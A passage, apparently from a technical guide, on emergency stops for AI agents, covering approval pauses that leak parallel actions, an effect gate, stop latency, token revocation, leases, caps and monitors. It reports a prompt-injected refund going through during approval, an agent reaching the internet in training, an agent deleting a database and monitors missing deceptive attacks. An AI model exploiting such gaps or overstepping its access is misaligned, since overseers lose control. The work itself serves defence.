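| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, in a thread | No. It refuses unsafe time limits. |
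| CrewAI | Has no approval before an action | Not tested | Yes, in a thread | The action completes before the timeout appears. |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework have no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan tested them with the programming language's standard features instead. The test programs contained no AI model, so the results describe only the frameworks. The results were the same in at least three separate environments. They apply to particular versions from 2026, and the suppliers may have since fixed some of the faults.

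### How often the sibling leak happens

The tests without a model show that the leak is possible, but it happens in practice only if a model combines the right calls in one step. Khan gave several models ten invented tasks, each with one consequential tool and two harmless look-up tools, and repeated each task 100 times. GPT-4o combined the consequential tool with a look-up in 14% of the runs where it used that tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. The rates varied widely by task, and GPT-4o reached 75% on one that involved clearing something up.

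For the live test, Khan ran the models on LangGraph with three tasks that were likely to make them combine the calls. An action took effect during the approval pause in 133 of 300 runs with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's chat model, for the total of 215 in 1,200 mentioned earlier. This happened every time a model combined the calls. Results with GPT-4o were similar on LlamaIndex Workflows (121 of 300) and LangGraph.js (143 of 300).

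These rates depend heavily on the test's design. The models had combined one consequential action with a harmless look-up, and Khan's program put the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on the other. If a company attaches the approval directly to the consequential action, presumably only the look-up would get through. The leak does real damage when one step contains two actions with side effects.

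Models seldom combine calls in this way on more natural tasks. Khan recorded 431 turns with tool calls on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks written by other researchers. Models made consequential changes in 71 of those turns, never together with a look-up. But GPT-4o made two or more changes at once in 9 of its 52 turns with consequential changes, while Claude always made them one at a time.

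Much depends on whether a task calls for two independent actions. For five jobs that did, such as publishing software and announcing it, GPT-4o requested both actions together in all 500 runs. Khan chose these jobs because they had two such actions, so the result doesn't show how common such requests are in ordinary work. Still, 45 of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and 15 of its 50 airline tasks need at least two changes.

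An attacker can also trigger this combination. Khan hid a refund instruction in a customer's support request and ran the request 100 times on each of four models. GPT-4o combined the refund with look-ups in 95 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. In the test program, all 121 refunds went through while the approval was pending.

There is little evidence of harm outside the laboratory so far. Khan found 13 public reports of related faults, mostly repeated actions and badly handled approvals, but no user described a second action taking place during a pause. Users may not notice when this happens, or may blame the tool.

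### A comparison with Temporal

Developers who want their software to survive crashes often use a durable-execution engine, which records every finished action so that the software can resume without repeating any. Khan ran the same four tests on Temporal, a well-known engine, to see whether switching to it would solve the problem.

Temporal solved only the problem of repeated actions. An action completed before the approval wait took place once, even after Khan shut down the program and made a new one go through the whole history again. But while one branch waited for approval, an action on a parallel branch went ahead as it had in the agent frameworks. (Temporal's documentation never suggests that one branch's wait pauses the others, so this is not a broken promise.)

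Cancellation in Temporal worked only for tools that sent heartbeats, which are regular short messages that show a tool is still running and let it receive a cancellation. A tool that sent heartbeats stopped without producing any effect, while one that sent none completed its work after the caller had seen the cancellation. Tools also finished their work after a timeout. A company that already uses Temporal should therefore have its tools send heartbeats, but it still needs a separate way to hold back parallel actions.

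### The effect gate

Khan argues that a framework with parallel branches must use one of three designs. It can make every action in a step wait for the approval, which loses much of the benefit of working in parallel. It can let actions through during the pause, as the tested frameworks do. Or it can require each action to get permission, just before it takes effect, from a component that tracks pauses and decisions.

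An effect gate is such a component. Khan built one called SoundGate as a separate program outside the framework. A framework's developers could build in the same thing, but a company would then depend on each of its frameworks having a correct version. The separate gate works with all of them, regardless of how they schedule their branches.

Before a tool performs an action, a short piece of code around it, the wrapper, sends the gate a request. The request identifies the run and the action and states whether the action needs approval. The gate then goes through these checks in order:

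1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released this action, it refuses the repetition.
3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the request until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

The tool acts only after a release. This gives the gate four properties, which correspond to clauses B1 to B4 in the stop contract.

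| Property | In the records example |
|---|---|
| Hold until decided | The customer e-mails wait until an employee approves them. |
| Reject cancels | Once an employee has rejected the bulk change, the agent can't get it through by asking again. |
| No repetition | If the harness runs a task again after a pause, the gate refuses to let the same e-mail out twice. |
| Fence on cancel | A forgotten thread that asks to write after the run's cancellation gets a refusal. |

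The e-mails wait only if the company has marked them as needing approval. The gate holds individual actions while the rest of the run continues, including any unmarked actions. This keeps harmless look-ups fast, but the company has to decide for every kind of action whether it may happen while another awaits approval.

The gate recognises a repeated action by a key, such as "refund for order 1234", that stays the same when the harness retries. If the harness generates a new key for each attempt, the gate treats each one as a new action and releases it. If two different actions share a key, the gate blocks the second. The records agent could build its keys from the customer number and the correction request. If it used the customer number alone, the gate would block a second, legitimate correction to the same record.

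#### Using the gate for an emergency stop

The important property for an emergency stop is the fence on cancel, which prevents the gate from releasing any more actions even if the harness is frozen, a worker missed the signal or a thread is still running. The gate also drops the requests it was holding, so a late click on "Approve" has no effect.

Khan's gate cancels one run at a time, which is too narrow for the contract in the example. The four workers could have separate runs, and a restarted harness would begin a new run that nobody has cancelled. The company should therefore give the gate one stop entry for the whole agent and make it check this entry first. The entry also has to survive a crash, as the contract requires. When Khan killed the gate abruptly and restarted it, its cancellations were still in force.

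If the tools can't reach the gate, they must treat this as a refusal. Khan tested this by never starting the gate and by killing it during a session, and the tools did not act in either case. A broken gate therefore halts the agent's work, which for the records agent is a nuisance but not a danger. If the tools carried on without the gate, any network failure between them would remove the protection.

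In tests on all six frameworks, the gate blocked every fault Khan had found, as long as the actions were routed through it. In a repeat of the 1,200 live runs, none of the actions got past the gate during a pause.

### Making every side effect pass through the gate

All of this holds only if every side effect has to pass through the gate, a condition security engineers call complete mediation. If a developer adds a new tool and forgets the wrapper, the tool can act even when the gate would block it. The wrapper is only 22 lines of Python, but finding every tool that needs one in a large program can take much longer than writing it.

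Khan describes several ways to meet the condition. A program can search the code for tools without a wrapper, but it misses calls the code builds while running. It is safer to have the operating system block the agent's tools from every network address except the gate's. An unwrapped tool then produces an error the first time someone uses it, so a developer finds the omission during testing instead of after an incident.

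Blocking the network doesn't stop a tool from changing a shared file that another program reads, or from passing data directly to a program on the same computer. Khan tested three such routes. An unwrapped tool could use all three when only the network was blocked, but none once the operating system also limited its access to files and other programs. These methods use Linux features, and Khan did not test equivalents for other systems.

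For the records agent, the database password is a good starting point. Workers that hold it can write to the database without going through the gate. If only a small program behind the gate holds it, the database rejects the login of any worker that bypasses the gate. This covers only direct changes to the database, so if the agent can also correct an address through the invoice system, that system needs the same arrangement.

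Even a complete gate depends on whoever approves actions. Khan's gate checks a secret code on every decision and rejects forged approvals, but it can't detect when a real employee clicks "Approve" without reviewing the action.

### What the gate costs

On τ-bench, asking the gate for permission delayed each change by a median of 1.1 milliseconds and at most 3.3, in tasks that took more than half a minute each. Khan ran 20 retail tasks with the gate and 20 without, and approved every change immediately. The gate released all 20 changes that the agent requested. The agent's success differed between the two versions on eight tasks, three of which went better with the gate. Khan attributes the differences to random variation in the models, since the gate refused nothing.

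The delay is longer if the gate writes each decision to disk before replying, which it must do for a stop to persist after a crash. On Khan's computer, the median delay was then about 7 to 11 milliseconds, depending on how many requests arrived at once. At 2 records a second, a delay of 11 milliseconds per record takes up about 2% of the agent's time.

### What the proofs cover

Khan also used mathematical proofs and exhaustive searches to check a simplified model of the part of the gate that decides whether to release an action. In this model, the gate never releases an action that was rejected, still needs approval, belongs to a cancelled run, or has already been released. One of the proofs holds for any number of runs and actions. A separate search checked about 75 million possible states of a small system, including those in which requests and decisions arrive at almost the same moment,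 and found no violation.

A proof about a simplified model does not automatically apply to the program that a company installs. To check that the two match, Khan ran the same 12 million random operations on both and compared the results after each one, and they never differed. For a few small cases, another tool tried the possible orders in which two parts of the actual program could run. These tests are strong evidence that the program follows the model, but Khan does not claim that they prove it.

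The checking uncovered two faults. In one, the gate could release an action twice if a tool repeated a request that was already on hold and no longer marked it as needing approval. Khan corrected both faults and added tests for them.

The proofs do not show that every side effect reaches the gate, that the gate will reply, that developers have written the wrappers correctly or that the operating system works properly. Like the Recuse experiments, Khan's work is a single-author preprint, and Khan measured the faults and also built and tested the repair. The test programs and logs are available for review, and the basic tests run without access to an AI model, so others can repeat them cheaply.

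### Actions that the gate has already released

The gate can't take back an action it has released. In the records example, the bulk change is a single tool call and needs only one release, so once it has begun, only the database can interrupt it.

The company can reduce this by splitting a bulk change into smaller parts that each need their own release. With parts of 50 records, a stop would let at most one part finish, provided that the agent requests each part only after the previous one is complete. If the agent requests all 40 parts in advance and the gate releases them immediately, splitting the change doesn't help. The company also needs to be able to handle a partly finished bulk change, and the log of old and new values is enough for that.

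## Finding and shortening the longest delay

An effect gate blocks every new action once a stop is in force, but the stop command must first reach the gate, and actions the gate has already released must still end. The worst-case stop latency is the longest possible time from the button press to the last side effect under stated conditions. For the records agent, it must not exceed the 5 seconds the company set aside for the software.

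Suppose a central stop server records whether a stop is in force, and the gate keeps a copy of this stop flag that it refreshes every 5 seconds. A write to one customer record takes up to 0.5 seconds. If the stop arrives just after a refresh, the gate keeps releasing writes for another 5 seconds, and the last one can take another 0.5 seconds to finish. The worst case is therefore 5.5 seconds, which exceeds the limit even though every part works as designed.

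### From the button to the last change

To find the worst case, the company follows the stop command through each program and works out how long it could wait there.

| Step | What can cause a delay | Longest delay for the records agent |
|---|---|---|
| Page | The browser is busy or frozen. | Almost none on a working page |
| Network | A weak connection loses the command, and the page has to send it again. | No natural limit |
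| Stop flag | The gate uses an old copy until the next refresh. | 5 seconds |
| Next check | The program looks at the flag only at certain moments. | None, because the gate checks before every write |
| Tool call under way | The call runs to its end. | 0.5 seconds for a write, 40 for a bulk change |
| Sub-agents | Each one learns of the stop separately. | None, because all four workers use the same gate |
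| Remote services | They finish work that they have already accepted. | None for the database, which replies only when a write is complete |

The delays add up when each step has to wait for the one before it:

worst-case stop latency = page + network + flag refresh + next check + longest call under way + remote work

Sub-agents that run side by side don't add to each other's delay, so only the slowest one counts.

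The stop flag can take a long time to arrive if several programs keep copies of it. In *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met*, Pan follows a typical flag through a company's systems. Saving the change takes about 0.2 seconds, and copying it to other regions takes 1 to 3 seconds. A cache may then serve the old value for up to 60 seconds, and each program checks the cache for updates only once a minute. The total is about two minutes, or three if a web page then has to fetch the flag. Pan gives no source for these figures, but delays can add up like this in any chain of copies, because each copy may refresh just before the one it reads from is updated.

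The stop server can instead push the change to the gate as soon as somebody presses the button. Pan puts the delay at milliseconds to a few seconds. A pushed message can get lost, so the gate should also keep refreshing its copy. The refresh interval therefore still determines the longest possible delay.

A harness that checks the flag only once per step can be late by a whole model reply and its tool calls. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of how long agents that operate a device by looking at its screen take between viewing the screen and acting. The delay averaged 6.51 seconds on a set of desktop tasks and ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds on Android phones. Such an agent could exceed a 5-second limit before its next action starts.

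Sub-agents add delay if each one gets the flag from the agent that started it. If each level refreshes the flag every second, a sub-agent three levels down may learn of the stop 3 seconds late. It is better for all sub-agents to read the flag from the same place. Having more sub-agents also makes it more likely that at least one will halt late. If each independently halts in time in 99% of stops, a group of four will all halt in time in about 96% of stops, and a group of a hundred in about 37%.

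Delays at remote services are the hardest to limit, because the services' owners decide how long accepted work takes. A mail server may hold an e-mail for hours and then deliver it. Unless the service offers a way to withdraw accepted work, the designer must treat it as damage already done. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that an agent it was testing had proposed a malicious code change to a public software project on GitHub. Staff stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access, but neither measure could withdraw the proposal from GitHub.

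### Why an average is not enough

With a 5-second refresh, the gate reads the flag 2.5 seconds after the stop on average, and the last write usually ends within 3 seconds. A supplier could truthfully say that the agent stops "in about 3 seconds", although some stops take 5.5. If the last write always takes its full half-second, about one stop in ten takes more than 5 seconds. Someone who tested the button ten times would still have about a one-in-three chance of never seeing a stop that slow.

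The average delay measured on a quiet day can also be too low an estimate for an emergency. A faulty agent may flood the network or database with requests, which would delay the stop command most when the damage is growing fastest.

A worst-case figure is only true under certain conditions, so the company has to state them and make the software enforce them. The 5.5 seconds depend on two:

- **The flag refresh succeeds every 5 seconds.** If the stop server doesn't answer, the gate may keep an old flag indefinitely. It therefore has to refuse all writes when its copy is too old.
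- **Every write ends within 0.5 seconds.** A write can take much longer if another program has locked the record. The database therefore needs its own time limit, after which it breaks off the write and undoes it.

Without these measures, 5.5 seconds is only the longest delay anyone has seen so far. Network delay has no natural limit either. If the command hasn't reached the stop server within a second or two, the page should tell the employee to use another control, rather than silently retry.

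Someone also has to keep the figure up to date. Pan points out that different teams usually own the agent, the flag service and the servers, and each can add a delay for good reasons. For example, a team that adds a cache to reduce the load on the flag service may make every stop a minute slower without noticing. Pan suggests making one team responsible for the whole delay and letting it refuse such changes.

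### Splitting long tool calls

The easiest improvement is to refresh the flag every second instead of every five seconds. The worst case for ordinary corrections then falls from 5.5 seconds to 1.5, leaving 3.5 seconds for the page and the network. Sixty requests a minute are a negligible load for a server.

The faster refresh makes little difference for a bulk change. If the bulk change starts just before the gate reads the flag, it runs for another 40 seconds. The total delay is 45 seconds with the slow refresh and 41 with the fast one, and the bulk change alone alters 2,000 records in both cases. To stop a bulk change much sooner, the company has to shorten the tool call itself.

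It can do this by splitting the change into parts that the gate releases one at a time. With 80 parts of 25 records, each part takes half a second, the same as an ordinary write.

| Flag refresh | Work under way | Longest delay | Records still changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 5 seconds | Ordinary writes | 5.5 seconds | about 11 |
| Every second | Ordinary writes | 1.5 seconds | about 3 |
| Every 5 seconds | Whole bulk change | 45 seconds | 2,000, plus about 10 ordinary writes before it starts |
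| Every 5 seconds | Pieces of 25 | 5.5 seconds | 275 |
| Every second | Pieces of 25 | 1.5 seconds | 75 |

These times start when the stop server receives the command, so the delays of the page and the network come on top.

Splitting adds little time. If each release from the gate takes 11 milliseconds, 80 of them add 0.9 seconds to a 40-second job. Smaller pieces would help less and less, because the refresh now accounts for most of the delay. Pieces of 5 records would reduce the worst-case delay only from 1.5 seconds to 1.1, while the 400 releases would add 4.4 seconds to the job.

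Some work can't be split. A transfer between two accounts has to happen completely or not at all, and a change to the structure of a database table may be a single command. The company can run such work as a transaction, so that the database makes the result final only at the end and undoes everything if somebody cancels it earlier. The cancellation should come from a separate program with its own login, since the harness may be frozen. Undoing a large transaction takes time, during which other programs may have to wait for the locked records.

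Even with pieces of 25 records, a person can't stop a bulk change in time. The company can tolerate 100 changed records, but 75 change after the stop. The person would therefore have to stop the agent within its first 25 changes, which take half a second. The company needs an automatic stop for this phase.

### Where to cut

An operator can interrupt an agent in five places, and each misses something.

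| Place | What it misses | What sets its delay |
|---|---|---|
| Model generation | Commands under way, and tool calls that the harness has already received | How soon the harness gets the signal and drops the reply |
| The agent's processes | Work on other computers, and programs that the harness no longer tracks | The time the system gives a program to shut down, and the number of computers |
| The effect gate | Actions already released, and any that bypass the gate | The flag refresh and the longest released action |
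| Credentials | Sessions already open, accepted work, and other keys the agent holds | The time until every service rejects the old credential |
| The network | Commands on the same computer, and accepted work elsewhere | The time to change the rules and break the open connections |

Ending model generation is quick because the harness can drop a half-finished reply without the model's cooperation. Su and colleagues built NightWatch, which does this when the screen changes while the agent is still reasoning, for example when a dialog box appears. NightWatch can also discard an action that the model has chosen but the harness hasn't carried out. It was designed to keep agents from acting on outdated screens, but a stop command could trigger the same two functions. Neither function affects a command that is already running.

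Killing processes can also be fast, but many systems first signal a program to shut down and give it time to do so. Kubernetes, which is widely used to run programs on servers, allows 30 seconds by default, long enough for the records agent to make 60 ordinary corrections. The company should shorten this time for the agent, or block its writes at the gate before shutting it down.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* treats an agent as stopped when it can no longer access systems and is no longer doing anything. Ending the agent's processes doesn't remove its access, because a relaunched agent could log in again, and revoking its credentials doesn't end its activity. A complete stop therefore requires several actions.

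Only the fastest cut has to meet the 5-second limit, as long as it covers every side effect. For the records agent, that is the gate. At the same time, a separate program can cancel any database command that exceeds its time limit. The system then kills the processes and revokes the login to prevent the agent from starting again and to stop anything that got around the gate.

### Revoking credentials

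Agents often sign in to other services with tokens, which are strings of characters that a service accepts as proof of permission. Under OAuth 2.0, a common standard, an agent may have an access token, which it sends with each request, and a refresh token, which it uses to get a new access token when the old one expires.

The delay depends on how the service checks the access token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two designs. In one, the token is a reference number that the service looks up with the server that issued it, so the agent's next request after a revocation fails. In the other, the token itself contains all the information the service needs, so a revoked token works until it expires unless the service and the issuing server have another way to communicate.

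The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. On some servers, an agent can therefore keep using its access token after an operator has revoked its refresh token. If the records agent had just received a 10-minute access token, it could keep writing until the token expired and change 1,200 records through ordinary corrections alone.

A stop program that uses this standard can also report success after sending the wrong token, because the server returns the same success code whether it has revoked the token or found it invalid. If the server is temporarily unavailable, the program must treat the token as still working. Even after a real success, the revocation may reach some servers later than others. The server also accepts the request only from the program to which it issued the token, so a separate stop program would need the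 agent's login details or an administrator's function.

The number of actions at risk is the agent's action rate multiplied by the time a revocation takes. API Evangelist (2026) relays an example in which an agent taking 100 actions a second could take 90,000 before a 15-minute token expires, although security staff would usually call such a token short-lived. During a 30-second delay, a person might take two or three meaningful actions, while an agent could make hundreds of tool calls.

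#### An example from Microsoft

Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* states that access tokens from Entra ID, the company's sign-in service, last an hour by default. If an administrator deletes a user's account, Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service for software teams, may take up to an hour to react because it waits for the token to expire, according to the *Continuous access evaluation* page for that service.

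Microsoft found that shortening token lifetimes made its services less reliable and didn't eliminate the risk. Instead, Entra ID now notifies services such as Exchange Online and SharePoint Online directly when an administrator disables an account or revokes its sessions. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) contrasts this with older methods, in which a service has to look up each token's status or the token's holder has to report that it is no longer needed.

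Microsoft aims to react in near real time but warns that the delay may reach 15 minutes. At 2 records a second, that is enough for 1,800 wrong records. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) reports that tokens in these sessions last up to 28 hours, compared with the usual 60 to 90 minutes, and warns that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good. If the notification doesn't arrive, a longer-lived token can stay usable for longer.

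The delay also depends on which setting the administrator changes. Removing an account from a group or changing an access policy can take up to a day to take effect, although Microsoft has reduced this to two hours in some cases. An employee who tries to stop an agent by removing it from the group that is allowed to edit files could therefore wait until the next day. Microsoft tells administrators to revoke the user's sessions when they need immediate results.

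These figures apply to human users' accounts, and Microsoft excludes guests from the fast method. A company whose agent has its own identity can't assume the same delays and has to ask the provider what delays apply to the agent.

Many databases have a similar gap because they check a password only when a program logs in, so changing the password doesn't affect connections that are already open. The records agent's stop program therefore has to block new logins and end the four workers' open sessions.

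### Closing the network

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants organisations to be able to "halt autonomous AI agent activity immediately" (Turner, *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*). This may require cutting both the agent's network access and its link to the model. The NCSC published this interim advice on August 20, 2026, and will eventually replace it with formal guidance (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

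Cutting the harness's link to the model stops the agent from deciding on anything new, unless the harness switches to a backup model, but the harness can still carry out tool calls it has already received. If the harness instead loses its link to the database and other services, it can't act on them, though the model can still answer its requests.

How much there is to cut depends on what the agent can normally reach. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, summarises four levels of network access in the guidance:

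1. The agent can reach the whole internet.
2. It can reach only destinations on an approved list.
3. It can reach only the service that runs the model.
4. It has no outside access, and the model runs in the same closed environment.

At level 1, an agent may have spread its work over many services before anyone stops it. At level 3, closing a single connection cuts off the model. Level 4 has no outside connection to close, so the operator has to stop the model and the harness inside the closed environment. The records agent needs level 2, with the database and the model's service on its list.

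Cutting network access can stop actions that a gate misses. Heaton points out that an agent without permission to change anything can still leak private data by putting it in the address of a web page it opens. Opening a page can also confirm an order or trigger a password reset. If the company has exempted web look-ups from the gate as harmless, only cutting network access will stop them.

To cut the agent off quickly, the operator has to end open connections as well as block new ones. Many firewalls apply a changed rule only to new connections, and the agent may keep a database connection open all day. Ending that connection may still not stop a bulk change, because the database may not detect the disconnection until it tries to send the result.

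The guidance also suggests keeping passwords and keys in a proxy, an intermediary program that adds them to the agent's requests. The operator can then cut off the agent's access by closing the proxy. The small program behind the effect gate handles the database password in a similar way.

### Leases and keepalive signals

All these cuts depend on a command reaching the right place, so if the connection fails, the agent carries on. A lease solves this by making the agent's permission to act expire unless the agent keeps renewing it. If the connection fails, the agent can't renew its permission and has to stop.

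Large unmanned vehicles have the same problem, because a remote operator who loses radio contact can't send a stop command. The operator's controls and the vehicle can therefore exchange keepalive signals, short messages sent continually to show that the link works. If none arrives for about half a second, the vehicle stops by itself. On an ordinary wireless network, a message and its reply usually take less than 10 milliseconds, which leaves time for many attempts within the half-second. When the operator presses the stop button, the controls send an explicit stop message, so the vehicle doesn't have to wait for the half-second to pass.

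The messages need numbers because a vehicle that only listened for a radio signal could mistake someone else's transmission for its operator's, or keep moving because an old message arrived late.

For the records agent, the message that refreshes the stop flag can also renew the lease. Every second, the gate checks with the stop server whether it may continue. A reply of "yes" allows writes for 3.5 seconds from when the gate sent the request, and a reply of "stopped" ends them immediately. If no reply comes, the gate keeps releasing writes until the lease runs out. With a working connection, the last write still ends within 1.5 seconds. If the connection fails just as somebody stops the agent, the last write ends within 4 seconds, 3.5 for the lease and 0.5 for the write. This leaves 1 second for the page and the network in between.

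A lease must also block late writes from a program that freezes. Suppose the gate checks its lease, the computer hangs for 30 seconds, and the gate sends the write when the computer resumes. The lease was valid when the gate checked it but has since expired. The database can reject the write if each lease has a number and the stop server tells the database which numbers are no longer valid. Alternatively, the write can carry an expiry time that the database checks against its own clock, if the clocks agree closely enough.

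#### False stops on a poor connection

A short lease stops the agent whenever the connection is interrupted for a few seconds, even if nothing is wrong with the agent. With a lease of 3.5 seconds and a renewal request every second, the agent stops when three requests in a row fail. If 1% of requests fail at random, it stops about once every 12 days. If 10% fail, it stops about 78 times a day, and at 10 minutes per restart, staff would spend 13 hours a day restarting it.

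Real connections are often worse than this calculation suggests, because failures tend to happen in clusters. A wireless network that drops out for 5 seconds loses every message in that time, however many the gate sends.

A longer lease would reduce false stops, but the company has almost no time to spare. With a 4.5-second lease, the last write could end exactly 5 seconds after the stop, leaving no time for the page and the network. Improving the connection is better. If the gate, the stop server and the database are in the same building, a poor connection between the workers and the gate slows the work but causes no false stops.

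The company can also make each interruption less disruptive. An expired lease doesn't have to count as an emergency stop that a person must release, because nobody has reported a fault. The agent can resume automatically once the stop server confirms that nobody has pressed the button since the lease ran out. The log should still record each interruption, because an agent that halts and resumes dozens of times a day may leave work unfinished, and its owner may be tempted to switch the lease off.

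This lease protects only the connection between the gate and the stop server. If the employee's laptop loses its connection, the server keeps renewing the lease even though the employee has no working stop button. The server could also exchange keepalive signals with the stop controls and renew the lease only while at least one of them is connected. If the lease depended on a particular laptop, closing its lid would halt the agent, so a wired wall button is more suitable. Keepalive signals can show that a stop control is working, but not that anyone is there to press it.

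## Automatic stops for events faster than a person

A person can trigger an emergency stop in time only if the damage grows slowly enough. An employee has 45 seconds to stop the records agent's ordinary corrections, but only half a second to stop a bulk change, even one split into pieces of 25. Software therefore has to trigger the stop for bulk changes. It is also needed when the agent works overnight and nobody is there to stop it.

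The trigger can be a fixed rule, such as "stop after 100 records", or a second AI model that evaluates what the agent is doing. A fixed rule is much faster, but it detects only what its designer thought to measure.

### A fixed reflex and a reasoning agent

An experiment with radio interference illustrates the difference in speed. A radio dynamic zone is an area where researchers may test wireless equipment outside the usual rules, as long as they protect the existing users of the airwaves. In *Agentic RDZ*, Nguyen, Gemmi and colleagues (2026) used AI agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 to help run such a zone. The equipment under test was a small 5G network, and the user to protect was a simulated satellite ground station on a neighbouring band.

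In each of ten trials, the researchers switched the network to full power and full bandwidth, which raised interference above the permitted limit. One agent measured the interference and worked out its cause. Ordinary software then chose the least disruptive of the agents' suggested remedies, which was to switch off the part of the channel causing the problem. Another agent applied the remedy, and the interference was then measured again to check the result. The process succeeded in all ten trials, and the median times for its four stages add up to 73.74 seconds.

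The zone also had a reflex, a small program without an AI model. Every 100 milliseconds, it compared the latest interference estimate with the limit. If the estimate was too high, it switched off a part of the channel that the system had selected before the experiment began. The design allows 200 milliseconds for this, or two checking intervals. The agents' loop took about 370 times as long, but the comparison is rough because the 200 milliseconds are a design limit, not a measured time, and the agents' loop includes the check afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues measured only the reflex's computing time, which averaged 0.14 milliseconds. The rest of its delay depends on how quickly new measurements arrive.

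The reflex is faster because the system has already chosen the response. It does the same thing whatever the cause, without diagnosing it, so any interference from a part of the channel that it leaves on would presumably continue. The agents found a remedy that kept 76% of the network's data rate, whereas a conventional system would have shut the experiment down. The two work well together because the reflex can limit the damage while the agents look for a better solution.

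A 74-second loop would be too slow even for the records agent's ordinary corrections, because the agent would change about 147 records in that time. A 200-millisecond reflex would let through only 10 records of a bulk change, if the database could stop the change immediately.

### Caps, rate limits and spending limits

The simplest automatic triggers count something.

| Trigger | What it detects | What it misses |
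|---|---|---|
| Cap on effects | Too many changes in total, such as more than 100 records in one job | Damage below the cap, and single changes that do great harm |
| Rate limit | Too many changes in a short time, such as more than 2 records a second | Steady damage below the limit, which can still reach 7,200 records in an hour |
| Spending limit | Too much money going to payments, purchases or computing | Damage that costs nothing, such as deleting a database |

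A rate limit can slow the agent or stop it. Slowing it gives people more time but does not limit the total damage. A spending limit has to count each payment before it goes out. Knight Capital's $2 million limit did not help because nothing connected it to the program that sent the orders.

The agent must not be able to change the limits or do the counting. Nguyen and colleagues put fixed limits on power, frequency, location and interference into a gate outside the agents. An agent can propose an action, but the gate calculates the effect itself and rejects anything that would exceed a limit, so the limits still hold if the agent's estimate is wrong.

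### Replacing the time limit with a cap

The effect gate in the records example can refuse the 101st record of any job that nobody has approved. The agent can then spoil at most 100 records, whether the employee notices after 45 seconds or after a long weekend:

records changed ≤ the smaller of (rate × time) and the cap

The gate blocks any change that would exceed the cap, however fast the agent works. If the gate releases a bulk change in pieces of 25 records, the first four pieces use up the cap in 2 seconds and the gate blocks the fifth. If the agent requests all 2,000 records in a single call, the gate blocks the whole call.

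This works only if the gate counts correctly:

- It has to count a record when it releases the write, before the write is finished. Otherwise, four workers could ask at the same moment when the count is 99, and the total would reach 103.
- All four workers must share one count, because four separate caps of 100 would allow 400 wrong records.
- The count must survive a restart, or the agent gets another 100 records each time the gate crashes.
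- It has to count records rather than tool calls. With a command such as "change every address in this town", the number may be unknown until the database runs it. The database can then count the changes before making them final, and undo them all if there are too many.
- A person, not the agent, must decide what counts as a new job. An agent that could split its work into ten jobs would be able to spoil 1,000 records.

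The cap also interrupts the agent when it is working correctly. At 2 records a second, the agent reaches the cap every 50 seconds. An employee who had to approve each further hundred records would get 72 requests an hour and would probably soon stop reading them.

The company could instead ask for approval once per job, after the first 100 records. If the agent is swapping every address, checking a single record can reveal the mistake. If only one record in 20 is wrong, a random sample of 20 has about a 64% chance of including at least one wrong record, and the employee still has to recognise it. The cap no longer applies once the employee has approved the job, so the company needs another safeguard against a mistake that begins at record 3,000.

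A better design would keep the cap in force and have a separate program compare each new address with the customer's request. The gate would then count only records that haven't passed this check, and the agent could work all day without interruption. The guarantee would be weaker, though, because a fault in the checking program could let wrong records through uncounted.

### Harms that a count does not capture

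A cap of 100 records makes sense because each wrong address takes about as much work to repair as any other. But a cap of 100 requests would not have protected the PocketOS database, which the agent deleted with a single request. One e-mail can also disclose an entire customer list. A single action can also make many others possible. If the agent gives another program access to the database, the gate counts one change but may not count the changes that program makes later.

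A company can sometimes solve the problem by limiting payments by value instead of number, and messages by how many customers' details they contain. It can also set a joint cap for a group of agents, since ten agents that each stay just below their own cap can together do ten times the damage of one.

No unit can measure the harm from an insulting letter or bad medical advice, because the harm depends on the meaning and on who reads it. For these, the company needs to require approval beforehand or use a monitor that can judge the content.

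### Monitors that judge behaviour

A monitor is a program, usually based on another AI model, that follows an agent's actions and checks whether they look wrong. It may detect that the agent has swapped two addresses or is trying to get around a restriction, neither of which shows up in a count.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes a monitoring system with several layers. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, small classifiers first look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. They pass whatever they flag, plus a random 5% of the rest, to a reviewer model, which reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigative agent reconstructs what happened.

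OpenAI does not run the classifiers on training runs of its most advanced models or on its internal use of Codex, its coding agent. The reviewer model checks this activity at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. A long turn could so go unchecked for some time, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September 2026 a model reached the live internet during training. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. That was quick enough to investigate while the training was still running. In the same 15 minutes, the records agent could make 1,800 wrong corrections, so it would also need a cap if its monitor were this slow.

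Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that it needs about 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use to produce their output, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

Monitors can miss a lot when an agent behaves deceptively. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor caught 8 of the attacks in every run and missed 20 in every run. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the results don't measure how often a monitor would miss an honest mistake such as swapping addresses. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which have since been fixed.

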